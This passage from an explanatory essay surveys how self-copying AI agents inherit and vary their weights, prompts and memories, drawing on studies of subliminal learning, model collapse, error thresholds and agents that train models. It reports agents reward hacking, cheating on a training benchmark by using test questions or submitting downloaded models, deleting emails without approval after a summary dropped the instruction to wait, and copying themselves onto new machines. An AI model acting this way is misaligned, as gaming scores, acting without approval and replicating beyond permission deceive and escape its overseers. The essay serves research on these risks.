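A change can spread because it raises an agent's score even if it makes the agent less useful or less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the term "misevolution" for two such problems. An agent may pick up unsafe shortcuts as its memory grows, or it may make and reuse tools that contain security faults.

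A customer-service agent might notice that it gets good ratings whenever it offers a refund. If it saves "offer a refund" as a lesson, it will give refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, and so will every copy that inherits the file. A tool the agent wrote itself can be worse, because other agents may run it without checking the code.

The Shanghai researchers report that reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve) and the reuse of unsafe tools both persisted at "non-negligible levels". Reminding the agents about safety gave only superficial protection. However, the researchers found that interaction on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents pick up text from each other, did not necessarily make agents less safe.

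*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a theoretical model of agents that create several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation measures the wrong thing, producing more variants moves the agents towards the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured scores keep improving. Selection based on real outcomes can eventually correct the error in this model, but it may take a long time.

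AIDE² shows that this doesn't always happen. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on only 38 cases of a type of programming task that had played no part in selection. The founder engaged in reward hacking in 21 cases (55%) and the final agent in 12 (32%), although nobody had selected for a reduction. The researchers had also hidden the selection scores from the agents during their tasks, which made those scores harder to exploit.

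One of the final agent's inherited changes repaired one task's scoring script, which crashed whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair may have raised the agent's score on that task without improving its solutions, and an agent that can repair a test could also weaken one. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of the agent's ability.

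Some harmful changes die out because they prevent an agent from reproducing. Nearly half the offspring in the Darwin Gödel Machine could no longer edit code, so they left no descendants. But a misleading note or an insecure tool usually leaves the copying process intact and can pass down the lineage, like a change in von Neumann's unit D. To find such changes, researchers have to measure the real result as well as the score. If removing the refund note lowers the agent's ratings but means its customers get the correct refunds, the lineage has inherited a harmful shortcut.

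## Inheritance through model weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors left the model's weights unchanged, so their agents inherited only code or text. Weights can also carry improvements. A lesson stored in the weights is always available to the copy, whereas a saved note helps only if the harness loads it. Getting the changed weights into the copy is the difficult part, and there are six main ways to do it.

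| Route | What the offspring gets | Resemblance to the parent | Main cost | Needs the parent's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file copy | All the weights | Identical | Moving the file | Yes |
| Copy with random changes | All the weights, a few of them altered | Nearly identical weights, but one change can break the copy | Moving the file | Yes |
| Copy, then fine-tune | All the weights, adjusted by further training | Close, apart from what the training changes | A fine-tuning run | Yes |
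| Adapter | Small add-on weights for a model that the offspring already has | Identical, if both use the same base model | A fine-tuning run, then moving a small file | Only the adapter, plus the same base model |
| Merging | A combination of two or more parents' weights | Partial resemblance to each parent | Little computation | Yes, from every parent |
| Training on the parent's outputs | Whatever a new model learns from them | Partial | Anything from a short fine-tuning run to something close to pre-training | No |

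An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a correction to them. In the most common type, LoRA, the correction to a table of weights W is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many as W. An agent could therefore pass on what it has learned by copying a small file, if the new machine already has the base model.

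Merging two models by averaging their weights dilutes the changes each parent passes on. Suppose both parents come from a base model w₀, and fine-tuning changed one by *a* and the other by *b*. The offspring's weights are w₀ + (a + b)/2, so it inherits each change at half its original size. If unrelated agents keep pairing at random and averaging, the variance of each weight halves every generation, and about 0.1% remains after ten generations. Biologists call this blending inheritance. To maintain variation, a population that reproduced this way would need a steady supply of new changes, or a merging method that takes some parts whole from one parent.

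An agent that runs on a closed model can normally use only the last route, because the weights stay with the company. OpenAI's fine-tuning service is a partial exception. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes researchers using it to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. An agent with an account could do the same, but the new weights would stay on OpenAI's servers, and its copies would lose them if the account closed.

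### A text that trains the next model

Hintze's main experiment passes on no weights at all. A small language model writes out a text, its genome, which is both a Python program and the training text for the next model. One generation has four steps:

1. Surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, gives the model the phrase "Let there be life!" and the model writes the genome one byte at a time.
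2. The box runs the genome, which creates a training program.
3. The training program builds a new model with random weights and trains it to write the same genome after the same phrase.
4. The box prompts the new model, and the text it writes is the genome of the next generation.

The model samples each byte from its own probabilities, so it occasionally writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. The box doesn't inspect or correct the genome. It also blocks access to the parent's model file, so the offspring can inherit only through the text.

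The founder's genome, written by Claude Opus 5.5, was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed the lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes in each. The samples contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, or 72% overall. If errors occurred independently at each byte, the error rate would be about one byte in 5,400.

All the mutations were lethal. In the code that saves the new model, one mutation changed the filename from "offspring.model" to "ox.tering.model", which the box does not look for. Almost any change to program code does this kind of damage, so the lineage reproduced without passing on any variation.

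To see whether a mutation could be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. One offspring then had "evs." where its parent had "ever", and it still worked. All 20 of its children had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children. Since all 40 inherited the error, the 95% interval for the chance of passing it on has a lower bound of about 91%. This is good evidence of inheritance, but a misspelt comment can't affect how often a model reproduces. To test selection, Hintze needed another founder, with settings that mutations could change gradually.

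Hintze also asked nine leading language models to write a working genome, allowing each one conversation and up to five attempts. The prompt explained what the box would do, and the model received an error report after each failure. Five models produced a genome that replicated and whose offspring also replicated: GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Laguna S 2.1 and Nemotron 3.5 Super. Grok 4.7 and Nemotron 3 Ultra failed, and one model was unavailable. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5, although that model had written the study's other genomes as a coding agent.

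Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, also succeeded. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran locally did. One conversation is too few to rule out that Grok or another failed model could write a genome. More importantly, none of these models reproduced itself. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that builds a tiny model able to write out that program, but the tiny model inherited none of GPT-6.1 Sol's weights or knowledge.

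### Random changes to the weights

Retraining in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried copying the weights with a few random changes. The founder, a model with 10,761 weights, wrote out a program as before, but this program loaded the model's own weights, changed each one with a fixed probability *p*, and saved the result as the offspring. The offspring then used the altered weights to write its own version of the program.

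The text also contained 64 instructions for a simple game in which a player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The founder's instructions handled 40 of 80 trials correctly. An agent whose program ran had a fitness of 1.2ᶜ, where *c* is the number of trials handled correctly. An agent whose program failed had a fitness of zero. One more correct trial therefore gave an agent 20% more offspring on average.

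Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 agents at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

| Chance that a weight changes | Mean number of changed weights per copy | Mean share of trials correct at the end | Highest share that any population reached, mostly early in the run | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 57% | 65% | 75 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% | 12 |
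| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% | None reported |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% | None reported |

The game scores, which include only agents that still worked, improved a little and then stalled, even though an agent with 60% correct would leave about four times as many offspring as one with the founder's 50%. The problem was that most changes that affected the text broke the program, because code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that each model wrote. At the highest mutation rate, harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them, and most populations collapsed. Even at the lowest rate, the share of agents that worked fell from about 90% to 75%.

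In twelve populations at the highest rate, a mutation inserted the two characters "#0" in the line that alters the weights. Python treats everything after "#" as a comment, so the program skipped the alteration and made exact copies. The change spread because its carriers' offspring had no harmful mutations. At that rate, about two thirds of ordinary copies had at least one altered weight, so exact copying was a large advantage, but it also ended each population's evolution.

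Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations tested under that rule died out.

The experiment gives strong reason not to mutate everything at the same rate, since the copying program and the game instructions need very different amounts of change. It is weaker evidence about large models. Hintze varied the size of the changes, the model's width and its encoding of the instructions only in single populations, and left open whether a better design could adapt. A large model also doesn't have to write out its copying program perfectly from memory, as these models had to, because an ordinary command can copy its weights.

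### Teaching a new model

The models in both experiments had learned little besides their own program. Hintze also used a model with general knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small Qwen model without the extra training for chat. It was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, far too many to include in a genome, so the offspring had to learn from text the parent generated.

The parent was too small to write a suitable genome, so Hintze fine-tuned it to reproduce a 14,258-byte program that serves as the genome. When run, the program collects text that the parent writes without being given a question or topic. It then trains a new model of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. It also occasionally trains the new model on the genome itself.

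After 2 billion tokens, the child could copy the genome well but had learned only part of what its parent knew.

| Measure | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes written that worked | – | 13 of 16, including 11 exact copies |
| Facts answered correctly | 79 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Attempts at easy Python functions that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium Python functions that passed | 64% | 14% |
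| Attempts at hard Python functions that passed | 34% | 0% |
| Margin over chance on seven benchmarks | 100% | 36% |

The last row uses a measure that Hintze calls recovery:

recovery = (child's score − chance) ÷ (parent's score − chance)

If guessing gives 25%, the parent scores 65% and the child 40%, the child has recovered 15 of the parent's 40 points above guessing, or 37.5%. The average is 36%, but results vary widely between tests. The child recovered 78% of its parent's margin on science questions that come with a supporting text, but only 12% on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

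On Hintze's fitted curve, recovery levels off at about 0.41 even with much more training, but a straight line fits the results equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain. Making this child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, which cost $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. A child trained on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and making 100 of them on one consumer card would take about four and a half years.

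The genome's own training setting was also too low to sustain the lineage. It called for only 100 million tokens, and a child trained on that many was sterile, meaning it could not write a working genome. Hintze overrode this setting for the founder's children to compare different amounts of training. The child trained on 800 million tokens wrote a genome that worked, but the grandchild was trained at that genome's own setting and was sterile. Changing this one number could fix the problem, but each generation would then need much more training.

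No experiment has measured how much knowledge remains after several generations of teaching. If every generation recovered 36% of its parent's margin, generation 2 would have 13% of the founder's margin and generation 3 about 5%. Later losses might be smaller, because the material that survives the first generation is probably the easiest to learn. Hintze expects every generation to lose something.

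### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Hintze's child started from random weights, but a student that starts from the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher that preferred owls, either by instructing a model to love them or by fine-tuning it. The teacher then generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that broke a strict format. They fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and this student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model had.

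The method also worked with other animals and with trees, and when computer code or mathematical reasoning replaced the number sequences. It passed on harmful behaviour too, as students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning, even though the researchers kept only correct answers that looked harmless. Neither people nor language models could reliably find the trait in the data.

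Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, as long as both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student trains to match the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the measure of failure, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

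Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative, whatever text the outputs came from. If the two models started from different random weights, Δ is large and this argument no longer holds.

Their experiments fitted the theory. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

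More recent results show that a shared base makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students from small models and compared each with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. This effect was usually tiny but real, since 5,010 students beat every control and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and counted any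 student that beat every control, which may be why they detected transfer between unrelated models when earlier tests didn't.

They also produced the effect by training all of a model's weights, so it can't be only a by-product of LoRA adapters, despite the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

Favourite animals are simple traits, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation when *Nature* published their study in 2026, according to Nature Asia. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. The two parents, the teacher and the original model, differed by 70.3 percentage points,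 and their students differed by 17.5. About a quarter of the difference was therefore passed on, which corresponds to an h² of 0.25. The student reached 59.8% when adapters were limited to one part of the network.

Students also partly inherited the other traits. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

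Offspring can also inherit a trait slightly different from the parent's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes developed preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's.

These results matter most for agents that copy their weights and then fine-tune the copy on text they have written. The parent and copy share a base model, so the text can pass on traits that neither the agent nor its owner intended to include, and reading the text beforehand may not reveal them. Copying a closed model's skills from its text alone is harder. When Dubiński and colleagues taught a model an arbitrary mathematical function, a student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities learned part of it. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned the answer format but nothing about the function.

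### What repeated training loses

Training on a parent's outputs passes on common patterns better than rare ones. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains this with a die. If ten rolls don't include a 2, and somebody reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. The chance of missing the 2 in ten rolls is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. In general, an outcome with probability *p* is missing from *n* independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A fact that the parent mentions in one text out of a million has a 13.5% chance of being absent from two million texts, in which case a child trained only on those texts can't pass it on to the next generation.

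Researchers call the result of many such rounds model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), models first lose rare patterns while their average performance still looks stable. Later their answers become less varied and less accurate, and in extreme cases the models produce nonsense. A benchmark average could therefore miss the early losses in a lineage of agents.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which each generation learns only from samples of the one before. Eventually a single outcome remains, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. In genetic drift, a neutral gene variant's chance of taking over a population likewise equals its starting frequency. Sampling that favours the most likely words removes rare material even faster, according to the review.

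As expected, after one generation Hintze's child model could recall more of the facts that its parent gave with the highest confidence (half) than of the others (a quarter).

Real lineages may lose less than this simple case suggests. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses in which collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. Hintze cites work in which adding real data in every round prevents collapse. He assumes that replicators would have no such supply, but an agent with internet access could download human writing or a public set of training examples. Exact file copying avoids the problem.

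### Agents that train models

An agent could also use training to make its copy better than itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures a closely related skill. In each task, an agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one data-centre processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent has to find training examples, write the training program and decide when to stop. The 28 tasks pair each of four base models with each of seven tests.

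In March 2026, the best agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained for general use. Much of the gain came from learning to answer in the right format, since the untrained models reached 18.1% when they saw a few worked examples first.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports 36.2% for an agent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance, as repeated runs of the same agent in March often varied by about two points. The 7.3-point improvement over GLM-5.2 in an ordinary coding harness is more convincing. On function calling, which tests whether a model can use software tools correctly, both agents beat the developers' own versions.

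These averages understate the gap between the agents and professional developers. An agent trains a separate model for each test, whereas the developers' figure comes from general-purpose models. To inherit all the gains, a copy would need seven sets of weights, or at least seven adapters.

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the harder goal of training one general model. A team of four agents trained Qwen3-4B-Base on public data for 104 hours, and the result matched or beat the developer's version on average. The agents recombined known methods, trained models on their own outputs, and merged the weights of each other's models, so the final model had several parents.

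Some agents cheated on PostTrainBench by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model from its developer and submitting it as their own work. When their automated judge caught such a run, Rank and colleagues gave it the untrained model's score. In a lineage, a downloaded model would look like a large inherited improvement, even though the copy's weights had not come from its parent. Comparing the copy's weights with the parent's would reveal this.

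The systems also differ in what one round passes to the next. In *TrainExplorer*, each attempt inherits a training recipe, changes one part of it and trains the base model again. The recipe plays much the same role as Hintze's genome. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) starts each round from the model that the previous round produced and keeps a record of failed ideas. Its weights can accumulate changes, including damage, over many rounds.

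In most of this work, the agent trains a different and much smaller model than the one it runs on. Opus 4.6 can improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but this doesn't change Opus. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. A model wrote its own training examples, and sometimes its own training settings, whenever it received new information. Fine-tuning on those examples permanently changed its weights. A second training process rewarded the model for examples that improved its later performance. The model helped to change itself, but it didn't copy itself or start any offspring.

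Models can be trained to train other models, and that skill can become part of their weights. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) creates practice tasks for teaching it, and *RSI-Prime* (2026) also trains models to do this. If this training works, even an exact copy would inherit a better ability to improve its own successors. *RSI-Prime* uses a newer version of PostTrainBench that leaves out function calling, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

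A self-copying agent would need more hardware for training than for copying alone. Training all the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters by a common method takes about 432 gigabytes of memory, eight times the size of the weights, not counting space for the training examples. Training an adapter takes far less because the base model's weights stay fixed, so an adapter is the more realistic way for such an agent to pass on what it has learned.

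Hintze lists copying and then fine-tuning as a possible route but did not test it. In his version, the offspring would inherit the weights and a set of training examples, and changes to the examples would be the mutations. This could avoid the damage that random changes to the weights cause, without having to train a new model from scratch. Others have built parts of such a system, including populations of models that merge their weights and populations of adapters on a fixed base model. Hintze knows of no system in which the training examples are inherited, changed and selected.

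## Where differences between copies come from

Selection needs differences between agents, and these have five main sources. The next generation inherits a difference only if it ends up in something the copy passes on, such as a prompt, a memory file or the weights.

| Source | Example | Do later copies inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | A transfer damages a file, or a model writing out its own code gets a character wrong | Yes, if the copy still works and passes on the faulty version |
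| Restatement | The parent writes out its instructions again instead of copying the file | Yes, because the copy has only the new wording |
| Adaptation to a new machine | The copy changes a setting to suit a smaller graphics card | Only if it saves the change in a file that its own copies receive |
| Replacement of the model | The agent moves to a newer model | Yes, if it copies the new weights; if a company hosts the model, all copies change together |
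| Deliberate redesign | The parent rewrites its copy's prompt to make it work better | Yes, if the copy passes the new prompt on |

Software can easily prevent damaged files by comparing hashes after a transfer and resending the file if they differ. This check doesn't work for restated text, because any new wording changes the hash, even if the meaning stays the same.

### The error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a genetic message. His argument also applies to a prompt that a model restates in every generation. If the prompt has L tokens and the model gets each one wrong with probability u, the chance of an exact copy is (1 − u)ᴸ.

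Now suppose agents with the original prompt leave σ times as many offspring as agents with an altered one. For every offspring of an altered agent, an original agent leaves σ offspring, of which σ(1 − u)ᴸ still have the original prompt. The original persists only if that number is above 1, or

(1 − u)ᴸ > 1/σ

A 2,000-token prompt with an error rate of 0.1% per token is copied intact 13.5% of the time, so the original must reproduce more than about 7.4 times as fast as its altered copies to persist. Small changes in the error rate change this threshold a lot.

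| Error rate per token | Chance that 2,000 tokens survive intact | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 2 in a billion | About 540 million |
| 0.1% | 13.5% | 7.4 |
| 0.01% | 81.9% | 1.22 |
| 0.001% | 98.0% | 1.02 |

Even above the threshold, the original can be rare. In the simplest version of the model, its share of the population settles at (σ(1 − u)ᴸ − 1) ÷ (σ − 1), where σ is the original's advantage, u is the error rate per position and L is the number of positions copied. With an advantage of 10, an error rate of 0.1% and 2,000 positions, that share is 3.9%.

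Below the threshold, the original prompt disappears, but agents with altered prompts may keep reproducing. If the altered copies cannot reproduce, the lineage is at risk of dying out. An agent that made 2.43 copies on average, 13.5% of them intact, would then leave an average of 0.33 copies that could reproduce.

### When rewording does no harm

Eigen's formula counts every change as an error, but many changes to a prompt don't affect its meaning. If 95% of the wrong tokens in the example were harmless, the instructions would survive 90% of the time, and an advantage of only 1.1 would be enough to sustain them.

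*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured wording and meaning separately. Models passed on short work briefs, each with twelve facts such as names, quantities and prohibitions. Each model saw only the previous version and had to restate all of it. After six restatements by a strong model, a separate grader could still answer at least 97.3% of questions about the facts in all five formats tested. In one format, meaning scored 8.3 points higher than original wording.

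With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much weaker model, 61% to 82% of the facts survived. In three formats, meaning now scored 3 to 5 points lower than wording, probably because names and numbers survived but were attached to the wrong facts. Comparing texts word for word can therefore make inheritance look better or worse than it is.

An average also does not always show how often a whole set of instructions survives. If facts were lost independently, all twelve would survive six restatements about 72% of the time at the strong model's lowest score and 9% of the time at the weak model's highest score.

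The formula assumes the same error rate in every generation, but the strong model lost the most in the first restatement and very little afterwards. It also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a model may drop a whole paragraph at once. Finally, it ignores repairs, although a capable model can often correct a misspelt word from its context.

A model can't restore information that the text no longer contains. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third restatement by the weak model. Three restatements later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The threshold is therefore most useful for passwords, file paths and code, where one wrong character matters and the model may be unable to infer the right one from the rest of the text.

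### Instructions along chains of models

Zeng told the models to pass on the complete brief. Models lose more information without such an instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment in which agents appeared to pass on a rumour with high accuracy. The original prompt had told the agents to be accurate, and when the researchers removed that instruction, the meaning decayed significantly faster.

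The changes also tend to go in particular directions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), texts passed along a chain of models drifted towards "attractors", such as particular levels of toxicity or positivity. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Restatement by the same model could therefore reduce variation between lineages. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion in translation chains grew with the length of the chain, and often with the number of languages or models.

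When a session gets too long for a model to read, the harness usually replaces it with a summary, and some kinds of instruction are more likely to be lost than others. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 it deleted emails afterwards without approval. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

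In their wider tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such side instructions, which limit how an agent does a task without changing its goal. Storing the instructions separately from the summary raised the figure to over 90%.

Summaries of real coding sessions lost much less. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 sessions and finds that summaries dropped 19% of 269 user requirements. Part of the gap arises because the 269 include descriptions of what to build, which summaries seldom dropped. They dropped 14 of the 39 instructions about how to work (35.9%).

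An agent that restates its prompt for each copy would therefore probably pass on its task more reliably than the limits on how to do it. If the task is to replicate, its descendants might keep replicating after losing an instruction to ask permission first. But if replication is only a side instruction, descendants that lose it would stop replicating.

Agents have more trouble passing on what they have learned than what they were told. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. One agent played each world eight times and kept its whole history. In a chain of eight agents, each played once and left its successor a note of up to 300 characters. The full rules fit in a note of that length, and an agent that receives them almost always wins.

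All six models learned less in the chain. After eight generations, the chain had reached the level of the single agent after about four games. Liu then changed one thing at a time to find the cause:

- When each agent received the complete record of earlier games, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did no harm.
- When each agent received a short note whose writer had read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the ten worlds where it was largest.

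Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. A writer who sees only one game and the previous note can't notice a pattern that takes several games to emerge. A self-copying agent can avoid this loss by copying the full logs and writing each new summary from them.

Repeated editing by models may damage code less than prose. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions, but 17 of 19 models handled Python files without loss. If that holds for agents that edit their own files, the harness code would change less than the prompt and notes.

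Software ran all these chains and no agent in them reproduced, so the chains measure how text changes but not how those changes affect the number of copies.

### New machines and new models

Suppose a copy arrives on a machine with a small graphics card and switches to a compressed version of its weights, which lets it run but makes it less capable. If the setting applies only to the current session, the next copy starts with the full weights. If the copy saves the setting, its descendants may keep using the compressed weights on machines that could run the full ones. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by moving a descendant back to the original type of machine and checking whether the difference remains.

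Undoing one visible change may not undo its effects. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent built up memories under a self-description that included instructions to be decisive and leave out most caveats. Restoring the original, more cautious description did not restore the agent's original behaviour, because the memories remained. Undoing a local change can also leave its effects in place if the agent has saved lessons that made sense only under the old conditions.

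Replacing the model can change an agent even when every file stays the same. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona and memories, which described an assistant that follows rules under pressure. They then pressured each model to break rules in 12 regulated fields, with 5,760 runs in all.

Some replacements changed the agent's decisions significantly and others did not. The persona and memories made one model much more compliant but barely affected the other two. All three models promised to comply, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference. Kang and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which notes with a fixed layout carried over reliably to a new model, while compressed prose notes shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points.

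Replacing an agent's model can be a mutation or a change in its environment, depending on who does it. In the Palisade tests, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen on a new machine. Any further copies would have inherited Qwen, so the replacement acted as one very large mutation. When a company updates a model that all the agents rent, parents and offspring change together. That is a change in their environment, though it can alter which inherited prompts work best.

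### Why copying tends to become more exact

At the opposite extreme from the error threshold, copying is so accurate that no variation remains. Selection tends to push populations toward this extreme. Hintze explains that most mutations with any effect are harmful, so parents that copy themselves accurately leave more working offspring. Selection can favor accurate copying even when more mutation would help the population in the long run.

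In one of Hintze's populations of 100 small models, only 5.5% of the founder's offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%. In organisms, random drift and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the mutation rate above zero. A computer can copy a file exactly with almost no extra computation, and some of Hintze's populations switched mutation off.

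A population that stops varying may do badly when conditions change. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) added random changes to a group of simple prediction models. In a fixed environment, such changes only make predictions worse. When the environment shifted unpredictably, the altered group contained the best model after about 80% of the shifts. The group did best when its models changed about as fast as the environment.

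This evidence comes from theory and artificial prediction tasks, and the models did not reproduce. An outside program also gave more weight to whichever models had recently been accurate. Without such a program, agents that copied themselves exactly could take over during a stable period, before the variation became useful.

One solution is to vary only some parts. Hintze gave another lineage a program that changed, in each copy, about 4 of the 64 instructions for the block-catching game. Outside the game instructions, an average of 16 out of 20 offspring were identical to their parent. A program chose among the offspring at every step, and the lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps, whereas the populations that mutated all their weights had stalled at about 60%. An AI agent similarly varies only some parts if it copies its weights and harness exactly but lets its memory change.

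The part that produces variation can itself change. At step 97 in this lineage, a mutation damaged the mutating program so that it could no longer write three of the twelve letters it used for instructions.

### Selection, learning and search

An agent that redesigns its copies doesn't have to wait for a lucky error. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which a population could adapt when its environment changes:

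- In **Darwinian** evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed, and the population changes because better-adapted lineages leave more offspring.
- In **Lamarckian** evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
- In **agent-directed** evolution, individuals also create several variants of themselves, keep the best one and then learn. They choose how many variants to try.

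Their work is a mathematical model with simulations, not an experiment on AI agents. In the model, every individual chooses between two actions. The first succeeds with probability *p* in each generation and the second succeeds whenever the first fails. Only individuals that chose the successful action have offspring, *m* each. If a share *f* of a lineage chooses the first action, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

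log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. A lineage that always chose the action more likely to succeed would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

Now *p* changes, and most of the population still behaves in the way that suited the old value. A few individuals already have the right behaviour, and their growth advantage is Δ. Learning closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation. In the long run, the growth lost through wrong behaviour shrinks at a rate of 2Δ under Darwinian evolution and −2 log(1 − λ) under Lamarckian evolution. Agent-directed evolution adds a further term for the best variant, so it is always faster than learning alone. Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution if

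λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In Lo and Zhao's example, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes Δ about 0.081, so learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. A Darwinian population needs about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss. A Lamarckian population that closes 10% of the gap per generation needs 22, and an agent-directed one that also tries a single variant each time needs 6.2. If learning closes only 1% of the gap, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than Darwinian evolution.

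Much of this result comes from the model's assumptions. Only one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour at the start, so most of the 145 generations of Darwinian evolution pass while that lineage grows. The model leaves out mutation, which could supply more such individuals. It also assumes that learning and every variant move behaviour in the right direction. Real redesigns often fail to do this. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, nearly half the edited offspring could no longer edit code. The model also counts generations rather than time, although a generation with many variants may take much longer.

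An outside evaluator chooses the best variant. If the evaluator has the wrong target, more search only brings the agent to the wrong behaviour faster. Lo and Zhao prove that the agent approaches the wrong target at the same long-run rate as it would approach the right one, and that its true loss settles at a fixed level.

Natural selection corrects the mistake slowly when the wrong target is close to the right one, because lineages with the right behaviour then have only a small advantage. If the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards 0.55, the correct lineage has a long-run growth advantage of only 0.005 per generation. Starting at one in 10,000, it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 114 at the original advantage of 0.081. If no lineage has the right behaviour, nothing corrects the mistake.

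### Do designed changes count as Darwinian variation?

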